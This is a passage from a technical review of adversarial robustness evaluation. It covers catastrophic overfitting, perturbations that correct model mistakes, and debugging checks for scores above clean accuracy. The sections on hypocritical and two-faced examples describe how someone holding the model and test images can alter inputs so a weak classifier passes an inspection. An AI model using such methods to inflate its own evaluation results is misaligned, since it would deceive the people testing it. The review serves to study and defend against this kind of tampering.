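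Zhao and colleagues tested a collapsed network against perturbations made on other networks, which had little effect, but those other networks were all stable. Na and colleagues found that iterated perturbations transfer best between networks trained by the same method. In one of their tests, an adversarially trained network had 55.8% accuracy under perturbations from an undefended network, but 28.5% under those from another adversarially trained network. Perturbations made on a second collapsed network would therefore be a harder test. Another reason for caution is that Boytsov and colleagues' randomised ensemble also did well under AutoAttack until an attack avoided its masked gradients.

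### Preventing the collapse

Single-step training is appealing because it needs far fewer gradient calculations for each batch of images than PGD with ten steps. Most methods for preventing the collapse therefore keep the single step and change something else. RS-FGSM adds a random start. N-FGSM uses stronger noise and does not clip the result to the budget. GradAlign penalises the network when the gradient at an image differs from the gradient at a nearby point.

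Lin and colleagues instead add a penalty for abnormal examples to the training loss:

penalty = (λ₁ · n/m) · (λ₂ · A + λ₃ · B)

Of the m images in a batch, n are abnormal. A is the average fall in loss on the abnormal examples. B measures how much more the attack changes the network's class scores on abnormal examples than on normal ones, and it is zero if the change is smaller. The λ values set the strength of each part. Lin and colleagues compared the methods on CIFAR-10, using the network from the end of training and 50-step PGD with ten restarts:

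| Training method | PGD accuracy at 8/255 | PGD accuracy at 16/255 | Seconds per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|
| RS-FGSM | 46.01% | 0.00% | 11.0 |
| RS-FGSM with the penalty | 46.14% | 23.87% | 11.2 |
| N-FGSM | 47.91% | 27.14% | 11.0 |
| N-FGSM with the penalty | 48.31% | 28.20% | 11.2 |
| GradAlign | 47.77% | 27.90% | 36.1 |
| PGD, 10 steps | 50.67% | 29.34% | 59.1 |

The penalty prevents the collapse at 16/255 and adds almost no extra time, although stronger noise alone does nearly as well. The penalty needs different λ values for different budgets. When Lin and colleagues left out B, the network still collapsed to 0.00%, so penalising abnormal examples for their number and falling loss was not enough without also limiting the change in class scores.

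Taking more attack steps does not always prevent collapse either. He et al. trained networks using PGD with a perturbation budget of 16/255 and found they still collapsed if each step was 12/255 or larger, regardless of the number of steps. At the same budget, networks also collapsed when seven PGD steps were used to choose the starting point for a single large step.

Mehouachi and Jabari (2025), in *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio*, changed the shape of the perturbation. They noticed that the collapse is common when training uses the ℓ∞ distance and absent when it uses ℓ2. FGSM moves every colour value by the full budget, even where the gradient is tiny and its sign is close to arbitrary. An ℓ2 step moves each value in proportion to its gradient. To find out how many values really matter, they compute a participation ratio:

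PR₁ = (‖g‖₁ / ‖g‖₂)²

Here g is the gradient, ‖g‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of its entries, and ‖g‖₂ is its straight-line length. For a gradient of (1, 1, 1, 1), the ratio is 4 because all four entries are equal. For (3, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1), it is about 1.2, but FGSM would still move all four input values by the same amount. Mehouachi and Jabari found that the ratio drops sharply when the collapse begins. Their method calculates the ratio for each image and shifts the attack from the FGSM step towards the ℓ2 step when the gradient is concentrated in a few entries.

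They tested the adaptive method on ImageNet by retraining an existing ResNet-50 at 6/255. Accuracy under PGD was 0.08% with plain FGSM training, 17.12% with N-FGSM and 19.79% with the adaptive method. Clean accuracy was about 48% for all three. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the adaptive method ran for 200 epochs without a collapse, although robustness declined slowly towards the end. The success of a method that responds to the drop in the participation ratio is evidence that the drop helps cause the collapse, though it could still be only a symptom.

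Such methods were difficult to compare until recently because each team used its own network and training schedule. In *FastAT Benchmark*, Pan and Yao (2026) reimplemented more than twenty methods and trained them all on the same networks for 100 epochs without extra data. Among the single-step methods on CIFAR-10, NuAT, which penalises differences between the network's outputs on clean and perturbed images, had the highest accuracy under AutoAttack, 50.10%. LIET, published in 2025, scored 49.99%. It removes label information during training, much as Kurakin and colleagues had advised nine years earlier for a related problem. PGD training with averaged parameters scored 50.49% but took 7,027 seconds, compared with 2,937 for NuAT and 2,605 for LIET.

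These scores do not measure how often each method collapses, because Pan and Yao tested the version of each network that had scored highest under ten-step PGD on a separate set of images. If a network collapsed later, they still tested the earlier version. Plain FGSM training scored 37.28% under AutoAttack in their results, even though Pan saw it collapse around the 20th epoch under the same training protocol. One method, ELLE, averaged 50.74% under ten-step PGD but 32.46% under AutoAttack, with a standard deviation of 25 points over three runs. That spread suggests that one run had almost no robustness left and that ten-step PGD failed to detect this.

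Pan's own remedy, from November 2026, uses the averaged parameters directly. After each epoch, the training program measures accuracy under PGD on a separate set of images. If accuracy has dropped too far below its best value, the program replaces the current parameters with their running average. Pan combined this rule with penalties that keep the outputs on clean and perturbed images close together. Half of the CIFAR-10 runs collapsed without the resets, and none did with them. The networks trained with resets averaged 50.45% under AutoAttack, matching PGD training with roughly half the computation. On CIFAR-100, they scored 27.15%, 0.25 points above PGD training. The resets did not prevent collapse in plain FGSM training, where the parameters drift steadily in one direction and the average eventually drifts with them.

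## Perturbations that correct the model's mistakes

Label leaking and catastrophic overfitting come from adversarial training, but a perturbation can correct mistakes in any model, even one trained without attacks. An attack that pushes a misclassified image away from the model's current answer may accidentally push it into its true class. Anyone who can compute an attack can also deliberately hide a model's mistakes by reversing the attack's direction.

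### When an attack corrects answers by accident

Four quantities determine the score after an attack:

- A is clean accuracy.
- s is the share of right predictions that the attack breaks.
- t is the share of wrong predictions that the attack changes to another class.
- q is the share of those changed predictions that land on the true class.

Of the inputs that the model initially gets right, a share 1 − s stay right. Of those it gets wrong, a share t × q become right. Adding the two groups gives:

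adversarial accuracy = A(1 − s) + (1 − A)tq

The product tq is the correction rate, c/(c + d) in the earlier two-by-two table. Splitting it into t and q separates how easily wrong answers change from what they change to.

Suppose A = 0.30, s = 0.2, t = 0.6 and q = 0.3. Of 1,000 inputs, the model classifies 300 correctly, and the attack makes 60 of those wrong, which leaves 240. The attack also changes 420 of the 700 wrong answers, 126 of them to the true class. The model now gets 366 right, so its accuracy rises from 30% to 36.6%. The other 294 changed answers move from one wrong class to another and don't affect accuracy.

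The score exceeds clean accuracy whenever (1 − A)tq > As. With two classes, a wrong answer has only one other class to move to, so q = 1. If the attack also changes right and wrong answers equally often (s = t), the formula becomes:

adversarial accuracy = A + s(1 − 2A)

This exceeds A whenever A is below one half. A model with 40% accuracy rises to 45% if it changes a quarter of its answers, and to 60% if it changes all of them.

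The result is similar with more classes. With K classes, if changed answers spread evenly over the other classes, q is 1/(K − 1). When s = t, the score then rises only if A is below 1/K, the accuracy of random guessing. For a model that does better than guessing, accidental corrections can outnumber new errors only if wrong answers change more readily than right ones, or if they change to the true class more often than chance predicts. Both are plausible, because a model's confidence is often lower on its wrong answers, so a smaller perturbation can change them, and the true class often ranks second.

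### Pushing away from the predicted class

An attack that raises the loss for the true label tends to push a misclassified image further from the right answer. Some evaluators use the model's own prediction instead:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, f(x)))

On a correctly classified image, f(x) equals y and this is the same as FGSM, so the two attacks differ only on the model's mistakes. If the image shows a frog and the model predicts "truck", FGSM with the true label makes "frog" less likely, while the version above makes "truck" less likely and may leave "frog" as the top prediction. Kurakin and colleagues' remedy for label leaking therefore makes it easier for a perturbation to correct a mistake by accident.

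Shen, Edalati and colleagues (2024), in *AdCorDA*, measured how often different perturbations correct a network's mistakes. They trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and perturbed the training images that the networks still misclassified:

| Perturbation | CIFAR-10 mistakes corrected | CIFAR-100 mistakes corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Small steps away from the predicted class | 99 of 176 | 51 of 451 |
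| Small steps towards the least likely class | 55 of 176 | 70 of 451 |
| Random black and white dots | 45 of 176 | 43 of 451 |
| One step towards the true class | 121 of 176 | 226 of 451 |
| Up to five steps towards the true class | 175 of 176 | 446 of 451 |

(For the third and fifth rows, the paper prints the CIFAR-100 total as 251, apparently a misprint for 451.)

Moving away from the predicted class corrected 56% of the mistakes on CIFAR-10 and 11% on CIFAR-100. These figures are tq, so q is at least as large. If the changed answers had been spread evenly over the other classes, q would have been 11% on CIFAR-10 and 1% on CIFAR-100. Changed answers therefore land on the true class far more often than an even spread would predict, at least in these networks. Even steps towards the least likely class corrected some mistakes, because they lowered the score of the wrong top class relative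 to that of the true class.

The correction rates are probably higher than they would be in an ordinary evaluation. Shen and colleagues wanted corrections, so they allowed fairly large perturbations. They also averaged over three random seeds, after finding that some attacks corrected almost no images with two other seeds.

The CIFAR-10 network classified 99.6% of its training images correctly, so correcting 99 mistakes would add only 0.2 percentage points to its accuracy. The attack would cancel that gain by making 0.2% of the correct predictions wrong.

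An evaluator can rule out accidental correction by perturbing only the inputs the model classifies correctly, as AutoAttack does. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues define adversarial accuracy the same way, so it equals A(1 − s).

### Adding one word to a prompt

Language models get many benchmark questions wrong, and small changes in wording can change their answers, so accidental corrections could easily occur in these models too. In *Prompt PerturbAItions*, Shimgekar, Goyal and colleagues (2026) took 300 questions each from ARC-Easy (school science), GSM8K (arithmetic word problems) and MMLU (academic subjects), and added one word to the end of every question. The word was polite ("please"), random ("banana") or one of three grades of insult. The researchers did not search for words that would fool the models, so this was a test of sensitivity rather than an attack in the usual sense.

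Five of the seven models scored highest with no added word. The other two did slightly better in some conditions:

| Added word | LLaMA-3.2-1B | Gemini-2.5-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.1% | 59.1% |
| Polite | 11.8% | 59.9% |
| Random | 10.0% | 45.9% |
| Mild insult | 11.5% | 59.6% |
| Moderate insult | 11.6% | 56.3% |
| Strong profanity | 11.8% | 46.9% |

LLaMA-3.2-1B's score rose in four of the five conditions and Gemini-2.5-Flash's in two, but none of these gains was statistically significant. The paper's text makes them look larger by reporting changes relative to the original score, so a rise from 11.1% to 11.8% appears as +6.5%.

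The results for individual datasets are no more convincing. The only significant gain was on the arithmetic problems, where LLaMA-3.2-1B's accuracy rose from 2.7% to 4.8% with a polite word. There were 105 comparisons (seven models, five kinds of word and three datasets), so chance alone could easily produce one such result. When the models could write answers of any length, LLaMA-3.2-1B gained in only two conditions, neither of them politeness, so its gains are probably noise.

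The net gains understate how many of the model's answers the added words changed. For strong profanity, LLaMA-3.2-1B's average gain per question was 0.0072, and Shimgekar and colleagues report that this gain divided by its standard deviation was 0.0319. The standard deviation was therefore about 0.226, and the average squared change about 0.051. No question's score can change by more than 1, so at least 5.1% of answers must have switched between right and wrong. Since the net gain was 0.7 percentage points, the added word must have corrected at least 2.9% of all answers and turned at least 2.2% from right to wrong.

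At those minimum values, s is about 20% and tq about 3.3%, so the perturbations spoiled a fifth of the model's right answers and corrected one in thirty of its wrong ones. Accuracy still rose because the wrong answers far outnumbered the right ones. With the same rates, a more accurate model would have lost accuracy.

### Attacks on a language model's stated confidence

Obadinma and Zhu (2025), in *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks*, measured s and t directly. They asked language models for an answer and a confidence level, such as "A, 80%", then altered the question to lower the stated confidence. Some attacks replaced words with synonyms, while others also swapped or deleted words. The search did not aim for wrong answers, so it had no reason to spare right answers or wrong ones. Obadinma and Zhu then counted how many originally right answers changed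 and how many originally wrong ones did:

| Attack | Models | Right answers changed (s) | Wrong answers changed (t) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synonyms | Llama-3-8B and GPT-3.5 | 22.2% | 34.9% |
| Substituted, swapped or deleted words | Llama-3-8B and GPT-3.5 | 42.0% | 74.0% |
| Substituted, swapped or deleted words | Llama-3-70B | 26.6% | 61.5% |
| Substituted, swapped or deleted words | GPT-4o | 13.3% | 32.5% |

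In every row, wrong answers changed on average 1.6 to 2.4 times as often as right ones. Obadinma and Zhu conclude that the models are most vulnerable when they are unsure of an answer, which would explain the difference.

The last column includes wrong answers that changed to other wrong answers, such as a change from A to B when the right option is C, so it is not a correction rate. Calculating the effect on accuracy also requires q, the share of changed wrong answers that become correct. If a test has four options and changed answers are spread evenly over the other three, q is one third. At the rates in the second row, accuracy would then rise only for a model whose clean accuracy is below 37%.

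With yes-or-no questions, every changed wrong answer becomes right, as long as the model still gives a valid answer. Accuracy then rises whenever

A < t/(s + t)

StrategyQA, one of the datasets in the study, has questions of this kind. When GPT-3.5 reasoned step by step, the attack that substituted, swapped and deleted words changed 29.5% of its right answers and 85.2% of its wrong ones. The threshold is therefore 74%. A model with 70% accuracy and the same two rates would score 74.9% under the attack.

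### Hypocritical examples

Perturbations correct mistakes much more reliably when they are designed to. *Facial Attributes* (2018), a paper on classifying features of faces, described the basic idea. It calls a misclassified image a "natural adversarial" image if an imperceptible change would make the model classify it correctly. The original image is then treated as the adversarial example, although nobody has attacked it.

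Tao and colleagues studied how someone could exploit this to get a bad model through a test. They call the corrected image a hypocritical example. It starts from an image that the model misclassifies, stays within the budget and receives the true label:

f(x) ≠ y, f(x′) = y and ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε

To find one, they ran PGD with the sign reversed, so that each step lowers the loss for the true label:

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ − α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xᵗ, y)) )

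With a budget of 8/255, this attack raised the accuracy of an ordinary ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 from 94.4% to 100%. Another ResNet-18 was trained on randomly assigned labels, about 90% of which were wrong. It classified 9.8% of clean test images correctly, no better than guessing, and 100% of the perturbed ones. A small untrained network with random parameters went from 8.6% to 99.6%. The attack worked less well on two larger untrained networks, which reached only 57.3% and 40.6%.

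Suppose a company will deploy a classifier only if it scores at least 99.9% on a test set. The ordinary network and the one trained on random labels both fail on clean images and pass on the perturbed ones. After deployment, they receive unperturbed images, and their real error rates return. Checking the labels would not expose the tampering, because the labels are correct and the pixel changes are too small to see. Tao and colleagues suggest that an attacker could plant such images on websites where developers collect test data. Another attacker could pose as a road cleaner and alter the signs on a route where self-driving cars take their permit test.

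Hypocritical perturbations could also hide an attack on the training data. In one experiment, a network was trained on images that had been perturbed to ruin its performance on new ones. It classified only 11.1% of clean test images correctly, which would normally alert the developers, but it scored 100% when hypocritical perturbations were added to the test set.

Adversarial training gives partial protection. Tao and colleagues tested networks trained with PGD and with TRADES, a method that penalises differences between a network's outputs on clean and perturbed images. The last column gives the share of each network's mistakes that the perturbations corrected, calculated from the other figures:

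| Dataset | Training | Under PGD | Clean | With hypocritical perturbations | Mistakes corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 0.00% | 94.38% | 100.00% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10 | PGD | 51.98% | 84.08% | 96.92% | 81% |
| CIFAR-10 | TRADES | 53.32% | 81.05% | 95.17% | 75% |
| CIFAR-100 | PGD | 28.21% | 59.19% | 84.87% | 63% |
| CIFAR-100 | TRADES | 30.00% | 57.27% | 82.88% | 60% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | PGD | 22.03% | 47.23% | 71.95% | 47% |
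| Tiny-ImageNet | TRADES | 22.03% | 47.86% | 75.04% | 52% |

Tao and colleagues also tried to push the misclassified images into each of the other classes in turn. In the adversarially trained networks, the true class was much easier to reach than an arbitrary class, especially on the datasets with 100 and 200 classes. This agrees with the high values of q in Shen and colleagues' results and suggests that the images that a robust network misclassifies often lie close to the true class.

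### Why lower adversarial risk need not mean lower hypocritical risk

Hypocritical risk is the share of inputs for which at least one allowed version receives the true label. It is the mirror image of the worst-case score, which requires every allowed version to receive it. Since both definitions allow the unperturbed input:

worst-case score ≤ clean accuracy ≤ hypocritical risk

A perfect classifier has a hypocritical risk of 100%, because all of its predictions are already right. The more useful figure is therefore hypocritical risk on misclassified inputs, which is the share of a model's mistakes that a perturbation could hide. The two are related as follows:

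hypocritical risk = clean accuracy + clean error rate × hypocritical risk on misclassified inputs

Adversarial risk does not depend on the share of a model's mistakes that a perturbation can correct. Suppose two models each classify 1,000 inputs. Both get 600 right, and an attack can make each model misclassify 90 of those, so both have an adversarial risk of (400 + 90)/1,000 = 49%. A perturbation can correct 390 of the first model's 400 mistakes but only 10 of the second's, so hypocritical risk on misclassified inputs is 97.5% for the first model and 2.5% for the second.

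In practice, PGD training lowered the share of mistakes that perturbations could correct on CIFAR-10 from 100% to 81%. This drop is a side effect, since a network that reacts less to perturbations will presumably change fewer of its answers, both right and wrong. TRADES addresses the problem more directly, because its penalty applies to any change in the output, whether or not the original answer was right. In theory, this lowers stability risk. Perturbations corrected fewer mistakes with TRADES than with PGD training on two of the three datasets above. Tao and colleagues attribute the exception, Tiny-ImageNet, to a penalty that was too weak for that dataset.

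They also designed a method called THRM for hypocritical risk alone. It uses the same kind of penalty as TRADES, but compares the network's output on the clean image with its output on a hypocritical copy:

loss = CE(p(x), y) + λ · KL(p(x) ‖ p(x_hyp))

Here p(x) is the network's list of class probabilities, CE is the cross-entropy loss, and KL measures the difference between two such lists. Raising λ makes mistakes harder to correct with a perturbation but causes more mistakes on clean images. For the same clean error rate, THRM left fewer correctable mistakes than TRADES.

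A low hypocritical risk does not ensure a low adversarial risk either. In a later test by some of the same researchers, a network trained with THRM on CIFAR-10 had 23.87% adversarial accuracy, compared with 51.72% for one trained with PGD. Tao and colleagues recommend TRADES to developers who want protection against both kinds of perturbation.

None of the tested methods removed the risk. The strongest guarantee came from a network architecture that limits how far a perturbation can change the output. For nearly half of its mistakes, provably no perturbation within the budget could correct the prediction. Against actual attacks, though, it did worse than TRADES and THRM.

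### Two-faced attacks

Hypocritical examples inflate clean accuracy, so a developer might decide to rely on adversarial accuracy instead. Tao and colleagues left open whether tampering could inflate that score too. Zhou, Tao and colleagues (2024), in *On the Vulnerability of Adversarially Trained Models Against Two-Faced Attacks*, showed that it can. A two-faced attack alters a test image in advance, so that the model will still classify it correctly when the evaluator attacks it. The tamperer looks for a change δ that keeps the loss low even after the evaluator has added the most harmful perturbation η:

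minimise over δ: the maximum over η of L(θ, x + δ + η, y)

Both δ and η must stay within the budget ε. Solving this exactly is difficult, so Zhou and colleagues alternate between two steps. They use PGD to find the η that raises the loss most for the current δ, then use it again to find the δ that lowers the loss most for that η. After several rounds, they discard η and put x + δ in the test set.

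Suppose that images lie along a line, that the model answers "frog" for every position from 0 to 10, and that the budget is 2. The model classifies a frog image at position 1 correctly, but an attack can move it to −1, outside that range. The tamperer moves the image to 3. The evaluator takes 3 to be the original position and can move the image back only to 1, where the model still answers "frog", so the image counts as robustly classified.

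On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 trained with PGD had an adversarial accuracy of 51.72% on genuine test images and 82.81% on two-faced ones. Ordinary hypocritical perturbations raised it to 78.58%, because moving an image towards its true class also tends to move it away from the nearest decision boundary. Zhou and colleagues then tested eight published models with different designs and training methods. The models' adversarial accuracy ranged from 46.87% to 68.59% on genuine images and from 81.71% to 90.16% on two-faced ones.

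Changing the evaluation attack made little difference. For the PGD-trained ResNet-18, the score rose from 51.00% to 81.47% under APGD-CE and from 55.02% to 82.68% under the gradient-free Square Attack. The evaluator's attack works properly in these tests but starts from the wrong images.

There is a limit to what a two-faced attack can achieve. If the model misclassifies the genuine image, the evaluator can always choose η = −δ, which undoes the tampering and restores the mistake. A frog image at −1, for example, can be moved to 1 by the tamperer and straight back by the evaluator. A two-faced attack therefore cannot raise the worst-case score above clean accuracy on the genuine images. The measured score on tampered images is made up as follows:

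score = share robustly right + share right but fragile × success rate on fragile images

The measured scores come close to the limit. Tao and colleagues' PGD-trained ResNet-18 had a clean accuracy of 84.08%. If Zhou and colleagues' network had about the same clean accuracy, its 82.81% accuracy on two-faced images means the tampering protected about 96% of the fragile images.

Zhou and colleagues define two-faced risk as the share of images that pass the evaluator's attack after tampering. They report that models with lower adversarial risk have higher two-faced risk. Part of this trade-off follows from the definition, because images that the model already classifies robustly count towards two-faced risk. Making a model more robust therefore tends to raise the figure even if tampering becomes no more effective. The success rate on fragile images avoids this problem, and Zhou and colleagues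 call it the more meaningful measure.

The proposed defence is to train with a larger perturbation budget than the evaluation uses. Networks trained at 12/255 to 20/255 were harder to misrepresent with two-faced images at 8/255, and they kept more of their real robustness than networks trained with a stronger TRADES penalty, but the attack still worked on many images. In the main experiments on hypocritical and two-faced examples, the tamperer had both the trained model and the test images, which would be hard for an outsider to get but not for a supplier who wants to pass an inspection.

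### Restoring attacked inputs and other uses

Corrective perturbations can also help a deployed model. *Rectifying Adversarial Examples Using Their Vulnerabilities* (Morimoto, Morita and Ono, 2026) uses them to recover the original class of an attacked input. Many defences detect and discard adversarial examples, but a self-driving car that discards an altered stop sign will fail to stop. Stopping at every suspicious sign would also be dangerous, since the sign might originally have shown a speed limit.

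Their method attacks the input a second time. It computes the gradient for the class the model currently predicts and pushes the input away from that class until the prediction changes. A small push often returns the input to its original class, because an attacker who wants an invisible change usually stops just past the boundary between two classes. In the earlier formula, pushing until the prediction changes makes t equal to 1, so the method's success rate is q, the rate at which the new prediction is correct.

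By the same reasoning, the method is likely to fail when an attack leaves an input well past the boundary, because the shortest way out may lead to a third class. Attacks that cannot use the model's gradients often do this, and attacks that aim for an unlikely class cause the same difficulty. Morimoto and colleagues report stable results against as many as seven kinds of attack, on images and speech, but they describe these two cases as remaining challenges. The method also needs a reliable detector in front of it. It assumes that every input is adversarial, so it would change the model's correct answer on a clean image.

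Other defences add a corrective perturbation to every input before classification. *Test-time Adversarial Defense with Opposite Adversarial Path and High Attack Time Cost* (2024) first moves images several steps in the direction opposite to PGD, using their true labels, and finds that this can improve adversarial accuracy. A deployed system does not know the true labels, so the proposed defence has to purify inputs along that direction without them. Like a two-faced attack, the defence moves an image deeper into its class before anyone attacks it. However, a defence treats every input the same way after deployment, so the improvement is real if it survives attacks designed with the defence in mind. Morimoto and colleagues note that an earlier method of this type, known as a reverse attack, markedly lowered accuracy on clean images.

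A perturbation can also change the object instead of the image. Salman and colleagues designed "unadversarial" examples that make objects easier for a model to recognise, even in corrupted images (discussed by both Tao and colleagues and Morimoto and colleagues). An operator who controls the objects can apply these patterns openly and keep them in place after testing.

Shen and colleagues used corrected images to improve the classifier itself. They replaced the training images that a network misclassified with corrected copies and dropped any they could not correct, which left an easier training set that the network classified entirely or almost entirely correctly. They then trained the network further with a method that adapts a model from one dataset to another, moving from the easier set back to the original. This raised a ResNet-34's accuracy on CIFAR-100 test images from 78.41% to 83.64%.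 Most of the gain did not depend on the corrections, because removing all the misclassified images instead and adapting the network in the same way raised its accuracy to 82.98%.

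## Checking and reporting a score above clean accuracy

An evaluator who finds adversarial accuracy above clean accuracy should first check that the two scores are comparable, then check whether chance could explain the gap, and only then look for a cause in the model or the attack. The first two checks take little computation, and an evaluator who skips them can spend days investigating a gain caused by a mismatched file.

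### Making sure the scores are comparable

A quick test is to run the complete attack program with a budget of zero. Every copy it returns should then be identical to the original, so the score must equal clean accuracy exactly. If it doesn't, the two evaluations differ in something other than the perturbation:

- Inputs: both scores must cover the same images. It is safer to match them one by one than to compare totals, because some programs drop an incomplete final batch or attack only the first few hundred images.
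- Labels: both scores must use the same true labels in the same order. The attack may aim at other labels, but the scoring may not.
- Preprocessing: the images must go through the same resizing, cropping and rescaling. Saving the attacked copies as JPEG files, for example, alters them a second time.
- Model mode: the model must be in evaluation mode both times. In training mode, dropout stays on and batch normalisation makes each answer depend on the other images in the batch.

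A randomised model can fail the zero-budget test even when the clean and adversarial evaluations use the same setup. Classifying the clean images twice shows how many predictions change without any attack.

### McNemar's test

The next step is to count broken and corrected predictions. In the earlier example with 1,000 inputs, the attack broke 90 correct predictions and corrected 130 wrong ones. McNemar's test gives the probability of a gap at least this large if the attack were equally likely to break a prediction or correct one. It uses only the 220 inputs that switched between right and wrong:

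χ² = (b − c)²/(b + c) = (90 − 130)²/(90 + 130) = 1,600/220 ≈ 7.3

The p-value is about 0.007, so chance alone would produce a gap this large about 0.7% of the time. A common variant subtracts 1 from the gap before squaring it, which gives a statistic of 6.9 and a p-value of about 0.009. For counts below about 50, *Model Evaluation, Model Selection, and Algorithm Selection in Machine Learning* (2018) recommends an exact calculation that treats each switched prediction as a fair coin toss.

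The test does not give the size of the gain, so an evaluator also needs an interval:

standard error = √(b + c − (c − b)²/n)/n = √(220 − 1.6)/1,000 ≈ 0.0148

The 95% interval is the observed gain of 4 percentage points plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, or roughly 1 to 7 points.

Treating 60% and 64% as scores from two separate samples would give a p-value of about 0.07, and the evaluator might dismiss a real gain. The same guide shows why pairing matters, using the example of two classifiers that score 99.7% and 99.6% on the same 10,000 inputs. If the first is right on 11 inputs that the second gets wrong, and the second is right on one that the first gets wrong, the p-value is 0.004. If those counts are 25 and 15 instead, each classifier's accuracy is unchanged, but the p-value is 0.11.

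A real difference can go undetected on a small test set. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) simulated two classifiers whose accuracies truly differed by 2 points. McNemar's test detected the difference about 25% of the time with 500 inputs and nearly 80% of the time with 2,000. With 500 inputs, the differences that reached significance averaged almost twice the true size.

Trying many attacks and testing only the most surprising score makes a false alarm more likely. A correction such as Bonferroni's divides the significance threshold by the number of comparisons. With ten attacks, the threshold would fall from 0.05 to 0.005, and the p-value of 0.007 would no longer be significant.

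A gain that is not significant doesn't clear the evaluation, because a score that merely equals clean accuracy also needs an explanation.

### Finding the cause

If the gain survives these checks, the evaluator can change one part of the attack at a time:

| Change | Result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Replace FGSM with many steps of PGD | Score falls far below clean accuracy | Label leaking, catastrophic overfitting or a single step that overshoots |
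| Replace FGSM with many steps of PGD | Score stays above clean accuracy | A faulty attack, gradient masking or altered test data |
| Build the perturbations from random labels | Predictions match the random labels more often than chance | The model reads the label from the perturbation |
| Attack the predicted label instead of the true one | Excess disappears | The excess depended on the true label, as in label leaking |
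| Attack the true label instead of the predicted one | Excess disappears | The attack was pushing mistakes into the true class by accident |
| Raise the budget | Score stays well above random guessing | A faulty attack or gradient masking |
| Use gradient-free or transferred attacks | Score falls below the score under PGD | Gradient masking |
| Use a trusted copy of the test data | Excess disappears | Altered or mismatched test images |

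Several of these checks come from Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018). *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* examined nine defences accepted at one conference. Seven relied on masked gradients, and new attacks broke six of those completely and the seventh partially. The paper lists five warning signs: single-step attacks beat iterated ones, attacks without gradients beat attacks with them, attacks with an unlimited perturbation budget fail on some inputs, random sampling finds mistakes that gradient attacks miss, and a larger budget does not make attacks more successful.

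*Improving Accuracy-robustness Trade-off via Pixel Reweighted Adversarial Training* (2024) reports results with none of these signs. The network's accuracy was 76.31% after one step of PGD and 43.65% after 20. On perturbations made using another network, its accuracy was 59.17%. As the budget rose from 8/255 to 16/255, 32/255 and 64/255, accuracy under PGD fell from 43.65% to 10.70%, 0.49% and 0%. On images where PGD caused no mistake, 100 random perturbations per image caused none either.

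The budget test ends at ε = 0.5 on the 0-to-1 scale, where an attacker can turn any image solid grey. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* therefore treats any score above random guessing at that budget as impossible. Smaller budgets are informative too. In *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021), FGSM steps of 20% of the usual length lowered accuracy more than steps of 60% or 100% after catastrophic overfitting. If the score is lowest at a small budget and rises at the full one, the single step is probably going past the harmful region.

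For the PGD test, the evaluator should keep doubling the number of steps until the score stops falling. If more steps make the attack less successful, plotting the loss at each step for a single image can show whether the attack is stuck or jumping around. For transferred attacks, the best source is the model most similar to the one under test, such as the same network without its defence.

Like the main comparison, the random-label test, which He and colleagues used on collapsed networks, has to account for chance. With ten classes, about 10% of random labels will match anyway, so a match rate of 12% on 100 images could easily be chance, but 40% on 10,000 images is strong evidence of a real effect.

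Tampering with test data usually raises accuracy both before and after the attack. It raises adversarial accuracy above clean accuracy mainly when the clean score comes from genuine images and the attacked score from altered ones, for example because a supplier provided the attacked files. Comparing the files with the dataset publisher's copy would reveal the tampering. If no trusted copy exists, the evaluator can collect new images.

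A defence can pass all these tests and still have an inflated score. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) examines a defence that adds random noise inside the network and shows none of the five warning signs. On 100 ImageNet classes at 4/255, one version scored 60.38% under ordinary PGD, compared with 50.94% for the same network without the noise. When PGD averaged its gradients over 25 draws of the noise, the score fell to 42.62%, so the defence had made the network less robust. *Imbalanced Gradients* (2020) describes another problem these tests miss, in which one part of the loss dominates the gradient and leads the attack in a poor direction.

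### A defence that scored higher under attack

SABRE is a defence that filters its inputs before classifying them. On recordings of spoken commands, its developers reported a clean accuracy of 83.57%, but 91.21% under FGSM and 95.68% under 20 steps of PGD. In *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, Carlini (2024) found a bug in the evaluation code.

The bug involved backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), a technique that Athalye and colleagues had introduced. BPDA helps when part of a model, such as a rounding step, has no useful gradient. The attack runs the real component to get the model's answer but uses a smooth substitute to compute the gradient. SABRE's filter already had a useful gradient, but the evaluation code replaced it with the gradient of a function that returns its input unchanged, which made the attack much weaker.

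Carlini restored the real gradient by changing one line. Accuracy on MNIST at ε = 0.3 fell below 5%, and then to 0% when the number of steps rose from 7 to 100. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 also fell to 0%. Carlini gives no corrected score for the spoken commands, so the bug probably caused that excess, but this hasn't been proven.

SABRE's developers replied that it filters more strongly when it detects more noise, so it may clean attacked recordings more thoroughly than the originals. This could explain why a weak attack raised accuracy, but it isn't evidence of robustness to stronger attacks.

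The developers then released three revised versions, and Carlini broke each of them. Against the last version, PGD raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 100%. Carlini reversed the sign of the attack's step, and accuracy fell to 4%. Reversing the sign is therefore an easy additional test whenever PGD raises accuracy. If accuracy then drops, the original attack was moving images in the wrong direction and producing hypocritical examples by accident.

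### Indicators of attack failure

Some of this debugging can run automatically. Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2022), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, defined six warning signs that a program can compute, each with a suggested fix:

| Indicator | What the program detects | Fix |
|---|---|---|
| Unavailable gradients | The gradient is zero or the calculation fails | Use BPDA |
| Unstable predictions | The loss at 100 very close points differs from the loss at the input by at least 10% on average | Average over many random draws |
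| Silent success | The attack found a misclassified copy but returned a later one that the model classifies correctly | Return the most harmful copy found |
| Incomplete optimisation | The best loss was still improving noticeably in the last ten steps | Take more steps or larger ones |
| Transfer failure | The perturbation fools a substitute model but not the real one | Attack the whole model, including its defence |
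| Unconstrained attack failure | The attack fails even with no limit on the perturbation | Change the loss |

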